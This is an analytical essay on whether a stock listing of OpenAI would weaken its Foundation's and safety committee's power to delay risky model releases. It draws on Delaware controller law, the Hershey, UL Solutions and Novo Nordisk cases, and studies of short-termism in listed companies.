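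The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that the guardians had too little power in both failures. Unilever gave away Ben & Jerry's Israeli business without the directors' consent, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced its board to back down. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an earlier law review article, treats the unchecked parent company as the danger at Ben & Jerry's. If that is right, a kill switch would give investors another way to defeat the mission, and mission-driven companies should instead make their guardians harder to override.

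This reply is persuasive about Ben & Jerry's, where a different contract could have stopped Unilever from transferring the Israeli rights. It works less well for OpenAI in 2023, because no charter can stop 700 people from resigning. The directors already had full legal control and still lost, so more legal power would not have helped them. Preparing a clear public explanation and building support among senior staff beforehand might have.

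Fried and Reiter concede that they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians, and that guardians who cost investors money but advance the mission may be working as intended. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts. Two cases are too few to show how often guardians fail, but they do show that people without a vote can put a board under too much pressure to maintain its decision.

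### Pressure that already reaches OpenAI

Employees have already reversed an OpenAI board decision, while the company was private. Their threat to leave can affect a safety decision before anyone resigns. Directors who expect engineers to take a halted project to a competitor may conclude that a halt would slow OpenAI down without making anyone safer. Fried and Reiter think this is one reason the current board will avoid a confrontation.

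A listing would make it easier for employees to leave. Employees of a private company often have to wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy shares from staff at a set price. Staff of a listed company can generally sell their vested shares whenever insider-trading rules allow, once any lock-up ends. More employees could then afford to resign, whether they think the company is too slow and want to join a competitor or think it is reckless.

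Pay in shares also affects employees who don't intend to leave. If a $1 trillion company lost $50 billion of its value, or 5%, an engineer with $2 million of stock would lose $100,000 on paper. The SSC relies on such people to run the tests and decide which results it needs to see. Even without hiding anything, they might weaken its oversight by accepting the more reassuring explanation of an odd result.

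OpenAI's staff already own shares, so they already have a financial reason to oppose delays. A listing would let them see immediately how much a delay reduced the value of their shares, but it would also let them sell some and invest the money elsewhere, so a single delay would threaten less of their wealth. The board could more easily address the pressure created by executives' pay. If a bonus depends on reaching a share price or revenue target by a certain date, the board could extend the deadline by the length of any safety halt.

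OpenAI's need for capital has already changed its structure. According to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after Altman's firing, and OpenAI responded with a plan to remove it. Fried and Reiter recount that SoftBank made new funding conditional on a for-profit corporation with no cap on profits. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI still removed the cap.

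A safety delay would add only modestly to the direct cost of raising money. A company worth $940 billion that raises $60 billion gives the new investors 6% of its shares. If a delay first cuts its value by $50 billion, they get 6.3%. The larger danger is that, when the company cannot do without their money, investors refuse to buy or first demand a change in governance.

Investors' pressure on the board might ease once OpenAI is listed. SoftBank could negotiate because OpenAI needed its money, but someone buying 100 shares on an exchange can only accept the price or not buy. The risk is greatest during the offering. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreements.

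### Pressure that a listing would add

Stock analysts publish forecasts of a listed company's revenue and profit, and the share price often falls when results miss them. Many companies also issue their own forecasts. Suppose OpenAI has told investors to expect $30 billion of revenue in a quarter, $4 billion of it from a new model. If the SSC halts the model, managers may have to lower the forecast in public. To avoid that, they might give the committee the model late, after announcing a launch date, so that even a two-week delay looks like a failure.

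OpenAI already gives its investors revenue forecasts. But while the company is private, if it misses a forecast, investors usually cannot sell their shares that afternoon, and it does not face hundreds of analysts every three months. US law doesn't require quarterly forecasts, so a listed OpenAI could reduce the pressure by not issuing them, though analysts would still publish their own. Statistical studies are needed to measure how much such targets change managers' decisions.

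Activist investors buy a stake in a company and campaign for changes. Their strongest threat is usually a vote to replace directors, a threat Peltz could make at Unilever. At OpenAI, an activist could instead publish letters, lobby other shareholders and managers, and argue that the Foundation should give up its Class N stock. The campaign would influence a safety decision mainly through executives who wanted the campaign to end. Large private investors can already lobby this way, but outsiders need a willing seller, and usually the company's consent, to buy shares.

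An activist could also try to remove directors. Fried and Reiter read the charter as requiring the votes of two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation does not own. If they are right, the Foundation could not use its ordinary shares to block a removal, and selling them would not weaken its position. An activist would need 67% of the other owners' votes, well below the 83% to 90% needed if the Foundation's shares counted. Microsoft's help would be almost essential. In October 2025 it owned over a third of the shares outside the Foundation, enough to block a removal by itself, though later share sales have probably reduced its portion to somewhat below a third. Fried and Reiter think the power to remove directors matters little, because the Foundation would choose the replacements.

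Owning stock could give SSC members a personal reason to protect the share price. The board that fired Altman apparently had little or no money in the business, since OpenAI let only a minority of its directors have any financial interest. Listed companies commonly pay outside directors partly in stock. If OpenAI did that, the SSC members who also sit on the company's board, probably a majority of the committee, would receive shares. A member with $3 million of stock would lose $150,000 if the company were worth $1 trillion and its value fell by $50 billion.

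A private company can pay directors in shares too, so this conflict may already exist. The public S-1 will have to disclose what directors own and how OpenAI pays them. This conflict would be the easiest of these pressures to remove, because OpenAI could pay SSC members in cash and bar them from owning its stock. They would still have an indirect interest in OpenAI's profits because, as Fried and Reiter point out, the Foundation's directors decide which causes get its money, and a richer company gives them more to distribute.

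### What a controlling stockholder owes the others

Shareholders who cannot vote out a controller may still be able to sue it. Under Delaware law, a controlling stockholder can owe the company and its other stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and with care. What these duties require depends on what the controller is doing.

Courts scrutinize a deal most closely when the controller has its own interest in it. They traditionally required the controller to prove that the price and the process were entirely fair. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) made such deals easier to defend. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* explains that a deal is now generally safe from challenge if either a disinterested board committee or a majority of the disinterested shareholders' votes approves it. A deal that takes the company private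 needs both. Delaware's supreme court upheld the amendments in February 2026.

Scholars disagree about which controllers benefit from the amendments. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that the old law still applies to controllers outside the new statutory definition, a reading that *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls "jaw-dropping". The dispute should matter little to the Foundation, because the definition includes anyone with the right to elect a majority of the board. In *Controllers Unbound* (2026), Bebchuk and Kastiel expect the amendments to let controllers take more for themselves, and expect public investors to lose more than controllers gain.

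A safety halt is different because the Foundation would not be buying or selling anything. The closest guide is the Delaware Court of Chancery's 2024 decision in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, about a controller who used his votes to block a plan to liquidate part of the business. The court held that a controller who votes must not harm the company or the minority stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. The 2025 amendments have since ruled out money damages against controllers for carelessness alone. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies Controlling Stockholders’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024) explains that controllers remain free to vote against a transaction or refuse to sell their shares. A controller who votes to change the status quo has to show that they acted in good faith, pursued a legitimate objective, had a sound reason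 to think the step was necessary, and used reasonable means.

This law is still unsettled. *Controlling Stockholders* (2026) reports that in May 2026 J. Travis Laster, the judge who decided *Sears*, defended it against two law professors who consider it a break with tradition.

At OpenAI, refusing to approve a release looks much like voting no, because it leaves the model unreleased. Dismissing directors who ignored the SSC would change the status quo, so the Foundation might have to justify it. Safety should count as a legitimate objective, because OpenAI Group's charter puts the mission first on safety issues. Fried and Reiter conclude that fiduciary duties would hardly constrain the Foundation on those issues. On other matters, the duties would constrain it only a little more, because directors of a PBC have so much freedom to balance profit against the public benefit.

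The charter leaves one gap. Under it, directors and officers who follow the safety clause do not breach their duties, but the passage Fried and Reiter quote does not mention stockholders, and the Foundation is a stockholder. Suppose the Foundation concluded that the mission required OpenAI to abandon its most profitable line of research, and replaced the whole board to make that happen. Because it would know that the other owners stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars, they could argue that it had harmed them intentionally. The Foundation could answer that its purpose was to protect the public, that the loss was a side effect, and that the other owners had bought shares in a company whose charter allowed it. The Foundation's argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on such a case.

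The two duties could conflict more directly over money. Suppose OpenAI Group offered the Foundation $40 billion to give up its Class N stock. If the Foundation's directors thought a sale would serve the mission, they would have to seek the best terms for the charity. But as the controlling stockholder, the Foundation would also have to treat the other owners fairly, and every extra dollar it received would come partly from them. Under the 2025 amendments, a disinterested committee could approve the price, but directors who sit on both boards would struggle to qualify. Unless OpenAI appointed new directors, its safest course would be to let the other shareholders vote on the price. These would include the public shareholders, who cannot elect directors but would gain that right if the sale went through.

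## Listed companies already controlled by foundations or bound to a public benefit

A charitable trust has controlled the chocolate maker Hershey for as long as the public has been able to buy its shares, and a charity's affiliate listed a safety-testing company in New York in 2024. On most readings, these cases contradict Aguilar and Bracy, two members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, who call OpenAI's structure unprecedented and write that it will be the first charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code to take a company it controls public.

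### The claim that OpenAI would be the first

UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, grew out of a nonprofit founded in 1894. In April 2024 its only stockholder, a nonprofit called UL Standards & Engagement, sold shares to the public at $28 each, and the company received none of the proceeds. At that price the company was worth about $5.8 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Safety Firm UL Solutions’ Upsized IPO Raises $946 Million*, 2024). The nonprofit sold 19.4% of its stake and received $1.03 billion after costs (UL Standards & Engagement, 2024). It planned to spend the money on its charitable mission and its affiliate's safety research.

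The nonprofit that controls UL Solutions kept a class of stock with ten votes per share. It sold more of its holding at $49 a share in September 2024 and at $78 in December 2025. After the second sale it still had 94.3% of the votes, according to the company's prospectus supplement (UL Solutions, 2025), though share counts in the company's annual report imply that it owned only about 63% of the company by then.

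Aguilar and Bracy's claim holds only if the charity has to own the controlling shares directly. The seller, legally named ULSE, files its tax return as a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization, not a 501(c)(3). But its sole member, the nonprofit equivalent of a sole owner, is Underwriters Laboratories Inc., which Granted AI's *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* lists as a 501(c)(3). UL Solutions (2024) describes itself in its prospectus as an indirect subsidiary of that charity. Hershey is a counterexample even if direct ownership is required. Milton Hershey gave his stock to a trust for a school in 1918, and the company listed in 1927, though Congress did not create the 501(c)(3) label until decades later.

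The UL offering shows that public investors will buy shares in a company even when a nonprofit chooses its board. It is weaker evidence of what they would pay for OpenAI, which is nearly 150 times as large. UL Solutions made a profit of $276 million in 2023 and paid its nonprofit parent $2.4 billion in special dividends before the offering. UL also earns money by checking whether products are safe, so its mission seldom requires it to give up sales.

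The nonprofit's control is also limited in a way that the OpenAI Foundation's control is not. Its special shares carry ten votes each, so it would lose its majority if it sold shares until it held less than about 9% of the company. Those shares also convert into ordinary ones in certain circumstances.

### How Pennsylvania stopped a charity from selling Hershey

The Milton Hershey School is a boarding school for children from poor families. In 2002 its trust owned 31% of Hershey's shares and held 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's money was in that one stock, so the trustees decided to sell control of the company and spread the proceeds across other investments. The trust deed gave them full authority over investments and did not require them to keep the shares.

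Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, reconstruct the events day by day. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the plan to sell on July 25, Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, where the company employed about 6,200 people, started a "Derail the Sale" campaign. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general and a candidate for governor, sided with them, although his office had urged the trust to diversify only months earlier.

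On August 12 Fisher asked the local court that supervises charitable trusts to require its approval for any sale, and he later asked it to halt the process. He conceded that the trust's investments were imprudently concentrated, but argued that diversification could wait and that the public at large was the real beneficiary of every charitable trust. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a trust achieves its stated purpose, in this case educating children, and that the deed did not make them responsible for the local economy.

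The judge sided with Fisher on September 4, expecting a buyer to cut jobs and close plants. He also thought the sale unnecessary because the trust's income had always covered the school's costs. The chewing gum company Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion and promised to maintain Hershey's commitment to the town, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*. About two weeks after the injunction, the trustees turned the offer down and abandoned the sale, and Hershey's shares fell to $65.

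Klick and Sitkoff separated the effect of this news from ordinary market movements by estimating how Hershey's shares would have moved each day without it and subtracting that from the actual change. The announcement added more than 25% to the share price, and the cancellation removed nearly 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which the trust lost roughly $850 million. The other shareholders lost about $1.85 billion because of a dispute between a charity and a state official.

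Klick and Sitkoff conclude that the intervention made both shareholders and society poorer. Their price data support the claim about shareholders better than the claim about society. A buyer may pay more because it expects to save money by closing a factory, and the share price does not include what the workers lose. The buyer might also have overpaid. Klick and Sitkoff reply that, whatever the reason for the higher price, the trustees gave up money they could have spent on children. That is a good answer where the trust is concerned, but it doesn't settle whether the town would have lost more than the trust gained.

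The injunction did not protect the jobs for long. In 2007 Hershey, still under the trust's control, announced plant closings, layoffs and a new factory in Mexico. The chief executive resigned soon afterwards, and the trust replaced several of the company's directors.

Just Food reported that the trustees promised to seek court approval for any future sale. Pennsylvania also passed a law, drafted in Fisher's office, on how trustees must weigh the effect of their investment decisions on the community. In 2016, Hershey's board rejected an offer of about $23 billion from the snack maker Mondelez, and in late 2024 the trust reportedly turned down another approach from Mondelez because the price was too low.

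The most important lesson for OpenAI is that Pennsylvania's Attorney General, Mike Fisher, stopped the Hershey Trust from giving up control of Hershey even though the trust's deed allowed a sale. California's Attorney General would start from a stronger position if the OpenAI Foundation tried to give up its Class N stock, because the Foundation has signed a memorandum that requires its directors to act for the mission. Timing could still be a problem, because California is entitled to 21 days' notice, and Fisher went to court 18 days after news of the Hershey sale broke and got his injunction after 41 days.

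However, Fisher used this power to protect local jobs, not the charity's beneficiaries. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are also elected. If the Foundation wanted to sell its control to a company that would move OpenAI's offices elsewhere, the attorneys general's political interests might well align with the mission. But if the SSC halted a profitable model and OpenAI began laying off people in San Francisco, those interests could lead an attorney general to oppose the committee.

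Hershey's earlier history also shows how a charity's dependence on one company can affect the company's managers. After the public learned in 1923 that the school relied on Hershey's dividends, managers avoided new methods of production and marketing because they feared endangering the children's income. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor rationed the company's products and built silos to store cocoa beans instead of expanding to meet demand. The OpenAI Foundation also has nearly all its wealth in one company, but it receives no dividends. The value of its shares depends on growth, so the same dependence could make OpenAI's managers less cautious.

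### How Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a Danish charity that funds science and health. It owns about 28% of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk through an investment company, Novo Holdings, but has about 77% of the votes, because each of its unlisted shares carries ten times as many votes as a share the public can buy. Public shareholders cannot outvote the foundation even though they own most of the company.

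By autumn 2025, Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak as the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. In August it had appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, to revive sales of its drug Wegovy. The board then proposed to add some directors with new skills and keep others for continuity, but the foundation wanted to replace many more. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides could not agree and that shareholders would elect new directors at a special meeting. In a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the directors cited the foundation's majority of votes as one reason for calling the meeting.

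Chair Helge Lund and six other directors stepped down at the meeting on November 14, 24 days after the announcement (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Only the head of Novo Holdings and four directors elected by employees stayed on the board.

Novo Nordisk's new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation when it nominated him. Deccan Herald lists him as not independent. According to Novo Holdings, he was to serve for a limited period and handed over the chair of Novo Holdings. Critics of OpenAI quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy call the foundation a better model because its board is fully independent. Since November 2025 that contrast has been less clear than they suggest, though OpenAI's two boards still appear to overlap much more.

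The episode is good evidence that a foundation with a minority of the shares can quickly replace a listed company's board, and will if it is unhappy enough. But the dispute was about how to run a struggling business. The foundation had the same financial reason to act as any large shareholder, and other investors could also hope to gain from the change.

The OpenAI Foundation could also use its power in this way. Suppose the SSC delays several models, a competitor takes OpenAI's customers and the share price halves. The Foundation's directors could decide that the mission needs a stronger company and replace the company's cautious directors with more commercial ones. The Class N stock lets them defend the SSC's decisions, but its terms don't require them to do so.

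### What research on Danish foundations has found

American examples are rare partly because tax law has limited private foundations' business holdings since 1969. The Hershey trust is exempt because it is a "supporting organization", a category that Congress apparently created partly with Hershey in mind, according to Klick and Sitkoff. Denmark, by contrast, has nearly 1,000 companies controlled by foundations. Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations* reports that companies in which foundations have significant stakes make up half of the country's main stock index. Researchers can therefore compare these companies with others statistically.

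Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, studied the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those owned by individuals or dispersed shareholders. This was surprising because economists would expect a company to do worse when no one can dismiss its owner and the owner keeps most of its money in that one business. Most later studies have found no significant difference in financial performance.

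The evidence on time horizons is clearer. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundations were much less likely than other owners to give up their companies. Foundation-owned companies also changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

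Thomsen and colleagues explain the importance of time horizons with the standard formula for discounting. A benefit that arrives in t years is worth

value today = future value ÷ (1 + d)^t

where d is the yearly discount rate. At a rate of 8%, $100 in ten years is worth about $46 today. At 16% it is worth about $23. They cite evidence that American managers use rates around twice their companies' actual cost of capital, which leads them to reject investments that would pay off. A foundation has no owners demanding dividends, no heirs who might want to sell and little fear of a takeover, so it has less reason to be impatient.

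These results are encouraging for anyone who wants OpenAI's owners to tolerate a delay. A three-month halt costs a patient owner much less than it costs one who plans to sell next quarter. But the studies measure only how patient owners are about profit, so they don't show whether owners would give it up.

Some of the longer survival of foundation-owned companies may also be due to which companies end up with a foundation, rather than to anything the foundation does. Founders choose which companies to leave to one, and they have most reason to choose a business that is already sound and likely to last. Companies that failed young were never left to a foundation. A cleaner test would use companies that foundations acquired more or less by chance, but those are rare.

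Company survival is also often a written goal of Danish foundations. Thomsen and colleagues define these foundations as institutions whose most important goal is to preserve a company. The OpenAI Foundation's mission includes no such goal, so research on owners committed to preserving a company can't show what an owner with its mission would do.

IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, a newer study covering 28 countries, finds that foundation-owned companies score about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings while remaining financially competitive. Such ratings reflect policies and disclosure as well as conduct, so a company could earn a high score without ever having withheld a profitable product.

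### The record of listed public benefit corporations

Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) that trade publicly or plan to soon. They include the online course provider Coursera, the insurer Lemonade, the egg producer Vital Farms and the eyewear company Warby Parker. There is no well-known case of a listed PBC's board giving up a large part of the company's value for its stated public benefit.

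This is weak evidence that such boards would refuse to do so. Most of these companies have been public for only a few years, and their public benefits are close to what they sell. Coursera, for example, spreads education by selling courses, so its directors rarely have to choose between education and profit. Boards also seldom announce that they have turned down profits. Delaware requires a PBC to report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but does not require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

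Investors do not seem to expect public benefit corporation (PBC) status to cost them much. In 2021 Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, asked its public shareholders to let it become a PBC, and about 99% of the votes cast were in favor. Shareholders would probably not have agreed so readily if they had expected the board to sacrifice a tenth of the company's value.

The online marketplace Etsy is the best-known example of a company that dropped a commitment after listing. It went public in 2015 as a certified B Corp, a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy was not a PBC, which is a separate legal status. Its share price fell well below its first-day level, and in 2017 an activist hedge fund pressed for changes. The board replaced the chief executive and cut more than a fifth of the staff. Etsy would also have had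 to become a PBC to keep its certification, but it let the certification lapse instead.

Etsy's directors could drop the commitment because it was voluntary and no one outside the company could stop them. OpenAI's safety clause is better protected because the company's board needs the Foundation's approval to delete it. But a listed OpenAI could, much as Etsy did, drop any promise that neither its charter nor its agreements with the states require it to keep, such as a promise to spend a certain amount on safety research or publish certain test results.

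### What the charities used their control for

The table compares the three listed companies with OpenAI as it is now. The Foundation's stake is the estimate from Not For Private Gain.

| Company | Controlling nonprofit's share of the company | Its power over directors | How it used its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey, 2002 | 31% | 77% of votes | Tried to sell the company; a court stopped it |
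| UL Solutions, 2025 | About 63% | 94% of votes | Sold shares and kept control |
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | About 28% | About 77% of votes | Replaced seven directors |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About 22% | Appoints all directors | Its safety committee formally requested two delays |

Hershey's trust, UL's nonprofit parent and Novo Nordisk's foundation used their control to decide who would own or run a company. None of them had a committee with the power to halt the company's main product on safety grounds. Not For Private Gain lists that power among the OpenAI Foundation's rights. Novo Nordisk's foundation could in principle install directors who would withdraw a drug, but the foundation seldom needs to consider this because medicines regulators already decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have to judge the safety of OpenAI's products itself.

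The SSC would also have a harder time justifying its decision than Hershey's trustees, who could point to a $12.5 billion offer, or Novo Nordisk's foundation, which could point to a share price that had more than halved. If the SSC halts a model and no accident follows, investors will know what the delay cost them, but the committee may never be able to show that it prevented any harm.

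## What statistical studies say about short-termism in listed companies

Short-termism means giving up a larger benefit later for a smaller one now. It could easily distort a decision about whether to delay a release for safety, because the cost of the delay appears in the next quarter's results and the benefit comes later. Economists have tested for decades whether stock markets make companies short-termist, and they still disagree.

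In the usual theory, short-termism can arise even when investors aren't foolish. Suppose a company earns $500 million a quarter and could spend $100 million on research that would eventually be worth $150 million. The spending would cut this quarter's profit to $400 million. Shareholders would see the drop but couldn't easily tell good research from waste, so some would sell. Managers who care about today's share price might therefore skip the research. In a private company with a few well-informed owners, managers could explain the spending to them.

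This theory concerns a company's own future profits. A dangerous AI model might hurt other people without ever costing its developer much, so even patient shareholders could object to holding it back. Research on short-termism therefore applies mainly to delays that would eventually pay for themselves, for example by preventing an accident that would drive customers away.

### Whether listed companies invest less

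In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2014), Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist present the best-known evidence of short-termism in listed companies. They used the accounts of American private companies from 2001 to 2011, and matched each listed company with a private one of similar size in the same industry, giving a sample of 2,595 listed companies and 1,476 private ones. Each year, the private companies added fixed assets worth 6.8% of their total assets, while the listed companies added only 3.7%.

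Private firms also responded more to new opportunities. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, they increased investment by about 1.2% of assets, against 0.3% for listed companies. The gap was wider in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, and it disappeared where they barely react. This pattern is hard to explain if private owners invest more simply because they like running bigger companies. Companies that listed without raising any money also invested less afterwards, although only their ownership had changed.

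But OpenAI is unlike both the listed and the private companies in this comparison. More than 70% of the matched listed companies came from the smallest tenth of the stock market. The largest tenth, where OpenAI would belong, responded to opportunities more strongly than the private firms did. Asker and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of larger private firms had fewer than ten shareholders and 83% had a controlling shareholder as manager. OpenAI already has many outside investors, so a listing would change its ownership less than it would change theirs. The data also left out spending on research and development (R&D), which matters more to OpenAI than to most companies.

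*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used US tax returns, which include R&D figures. It found that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on R&D relative to their assets. Pressure over earnings reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

An earlier version of their paper, *The Long and the Short of It* (2019), gives more detail on the method. The returns cover 2004 to 2015 and companies with assets between $1 million and $1 billion. The researchers reweighted the sample so that the two groups had similar size distributions within each industry. They also followed companies through their IPOs and found that R&D's share of total investment rose by about 17 percentage points and stayed higher for at least ten years.

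Feldman and colleagues concede that the listing may not have caused the increase, because companies may go public to pay for research they have already planned. *Access to Capital and the IPO Decision* (Almazan, Swem and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence for that explanation. Among the American private firms it studied, those that needed more outside capital were more likely to list, and they invested more afterwards. OpenAI fits this description well, since Altman and Friar have both cited its need for capital as a reason to list.

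Results also differ between industries. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) examined 74,670 natural gas projects and found that private firms responded less to investment opportunities than listed firms did, the opposite of the pattern in the matched accounts. Asker and colleagues think the two results are compatible because share prices react more to earnings news in some industries than in others.

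The tax data are the better guide for OpenAI because they include R&D. They give little reason to expect a listed OpenAI to spend less on research overall, but they don't show what kind of research it would pay for.

### How an offering changes the research itself

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) uses patents to study what kind of research companies do after listing. Comparing a company's patents before and after its IPO would not isolate the effect of listing, because companies often list soon after a breakthrough, and their next patents would probably be less impressive even if they had stayed private.

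Bernstein therefore looked only at companies that had filed to go public. In his 2011 draft, 1,488 of them completed the offering and 323 withdrew, all between 1985 and 2003. Companies with better prospects may be more likely to complete an offering, which would bias the comparison. To address this, Bernstein used changes in the NASDAQ index in the two months after each company filed. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw, but should have little to do with how good its research will be over the next five years.

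The draft illustrates the method with an imaginary market that has equal numbers of strong, middling and weak companies. Strong companies always list, weak ones always withdraw, and middling ones list only if the market rises. In this example, their patents would score 13, 10 and 7 respectively if they stayed private, and listing would lower each score by 3 points.

| Company | If the market rises | If the market falls |
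|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lists, scores 10 | Lists, scores 10 |
| Middling | Lists, scores 7 | Withdraws, scores 10 |
| Weak | Withdraws, scores 7 | Withdraws, scores 7 |

If rises and falls are equally likely, the companies that list score 9 on average and those that withdraw score 8. Listing seems to help, because the strong companies all list. Comparing the two columns avoids this mistake. The average is 8 when the market rises and 9 when it falls, while the share of companies that list is two-thirds in one case and one-third in the other. Dividing one difference by the other gives

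effect of listing = (8 − 9) ÷ (2/3 − 1/3) = −3

which is the true effect.

The method would fail if market swings affected research in some other way, for instance by revealing which technologies were promising. Bernstein therefore scored each patent only against others from the same year and field. He also found that market swings in the two months after companies made their decision, which came too late to influence it, did not predict later research.

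Going public reduced the novelty of companies' patents by 40%, as measured by how often later patents cited them, but did not change the number of patents. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed dropped by 48%, according to Andrews's (2013) summary of the research for Stanford's business school. The listed companies offset some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies. After five years, bought patents made up almost a third of their portfolios and were better than the ones they produced themselves.

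The estimate applies to companies whose plans to list depend on the market. OpenAI may be one of them, since it reportedly decided to wait partly because SpaceX's share price was falling. But OpenAI is much larger than the companies in the sample, which ended in 2003. Patent citations are also a poor measure of AI research, because developers keep many of their best methods secret.

Other researchers have found similar changes. Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, report that listed companies' patents from 1997 to 2008 relied more on existing knowledge than private companies' patents did and were less likely to enter new fields. They consider the stock market's shorter investment horizon a key reason. *The effects of going public on firm profitability and strategy* (2025) applies a method like Bernstein's to public offerings in 16 European countries. It finds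 that listing made companies more profitable and increased sales per employee, which fits a shift from invention toward selling.

A similar shift at OpenAI could make its models safer or less safe. A company that concentrates on selling existing models might be slower to build radically new and dangerous ones, but it might also cut safety research that isn't tied to a product. Losing experienced staff would be more clearly harmful, because the SSC depends on people who know the models well. Bernstein (2012), in *IPOs and Innovation*, adds that departures may be good for society if the inventors start new ventures, but an AI safety researcher who leaves to start a company no longer tests OpenAI's models.

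### What managers say, and when they cut spending

In 2005, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal published a survey of 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even at a small cost to the company's value. The questions were hypothetical, and "small" could mean very little, but the executives were less likely to exaggerate behavior that reflects badly on them.

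SMU's *The Cost of Being Short Term* (2026) describes a newer study, in which Nuri Ersahin and colleagues used census data on American factories from 1988 to 2013. They studied companies that were about to miss analysts' forecasts and bought back their own shares to avoid it. A company with a profit of $99 million and 100 million shares earns 99 cents a share. If it buys back a million shares, it earns a dollar a share.

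Over the next three years, productivity at these companies fell by about 1.3%. Managers cut investment at productive and unproductive factories alike, but they cut technical and supervisory staff mainly at the most productive ones. Companies that resort to such buybacks may already be in trouble, which could explain part of the decline. The pattern of cuts is still worrying for OpenAI, which needs skilled people to test its products, because safety testers, like those technical staff, are easy to cut without an immediate drop in sales.

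Executives' pay can also make them impatient. Companies often pay them in shares that they may sell only after a set date, when the shares vest. Asker and colleagues report that Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that companies tend to cut R&D, advertising and capital spending when their chief executive's shares are about to vest. Boards usually set vesting dates years in advance, so a coincidental shortage of good projects is unlikely to explain the cuts. The trade magazine CFO describes two studies that also link vesting to share buybacks, acquisitions and more optimistic forecasts. However, a company that cuts spending in one quarter may only be postponing it, in which case the cut would do less damage than these results suggest.

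Ladika and Sautner studied an accounting change in the mid-2000s that led many companies to let stock options vest early. Chief executives whose incentives became more short-term as a result spent less on long-term investment. Because the accounting rule caused the change in vesting, the study is better evidence that short-term incentives reduce long-term investment than a simple comparison of companies with different pay.

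The finding could apply to OpenAI no matter who appoints its directors. An executive whose shares vest in March has a reason to want a big launch in February, and the Foundation's Class N stock doesn't remove that incentive.

Studies of quarterly reporting are less consistent. American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, at different times. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam compared companies that had started reporting more often with companies that had not, and found a large drop in investment among the first group. Britain required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found that the requirement had no significant effect on investment, and that fewer than 10% of the companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015.

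The American evidence is more than half a century old and comes from an economy dominated by manufacturing. The British evidence is newer, but companies were allowed to fill the required reports mostly with description, so the reports may have put less pressure on managers than American ones do. If the SEC adopts its proposal for half-yearly reports, investors may still expect a company as closely watched as OpenAI to report every quarter.

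### Injuries at work

No study has measured how a listing affects the safety of AI systems. The nearest evidence is about employee injuries, which many American employers must record.

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel linked injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the earnings of 868 listed companies. They focused on companies that exactly met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share, because managers have often worked to produce such narrow successes. In the median workplace of these companies, about 1 worker in 24 had a recorded injury, compared with 1 in 27 at other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at the companies that just met or beat forecasts. Their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's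 *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), gives a figure of roughly 12%.

At the companies that narrowly succeeded, injuries were more common where each worker produced more and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes safety training. The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised insurance costs, and where companies depended on government contracts they could lose over a poor safety record. Managers seem to have taken more care when others made injuries expensive or hard to ignore. The SSC could have a similar effect at OpenAI if managers expect it to refuse a release after rushed testing.

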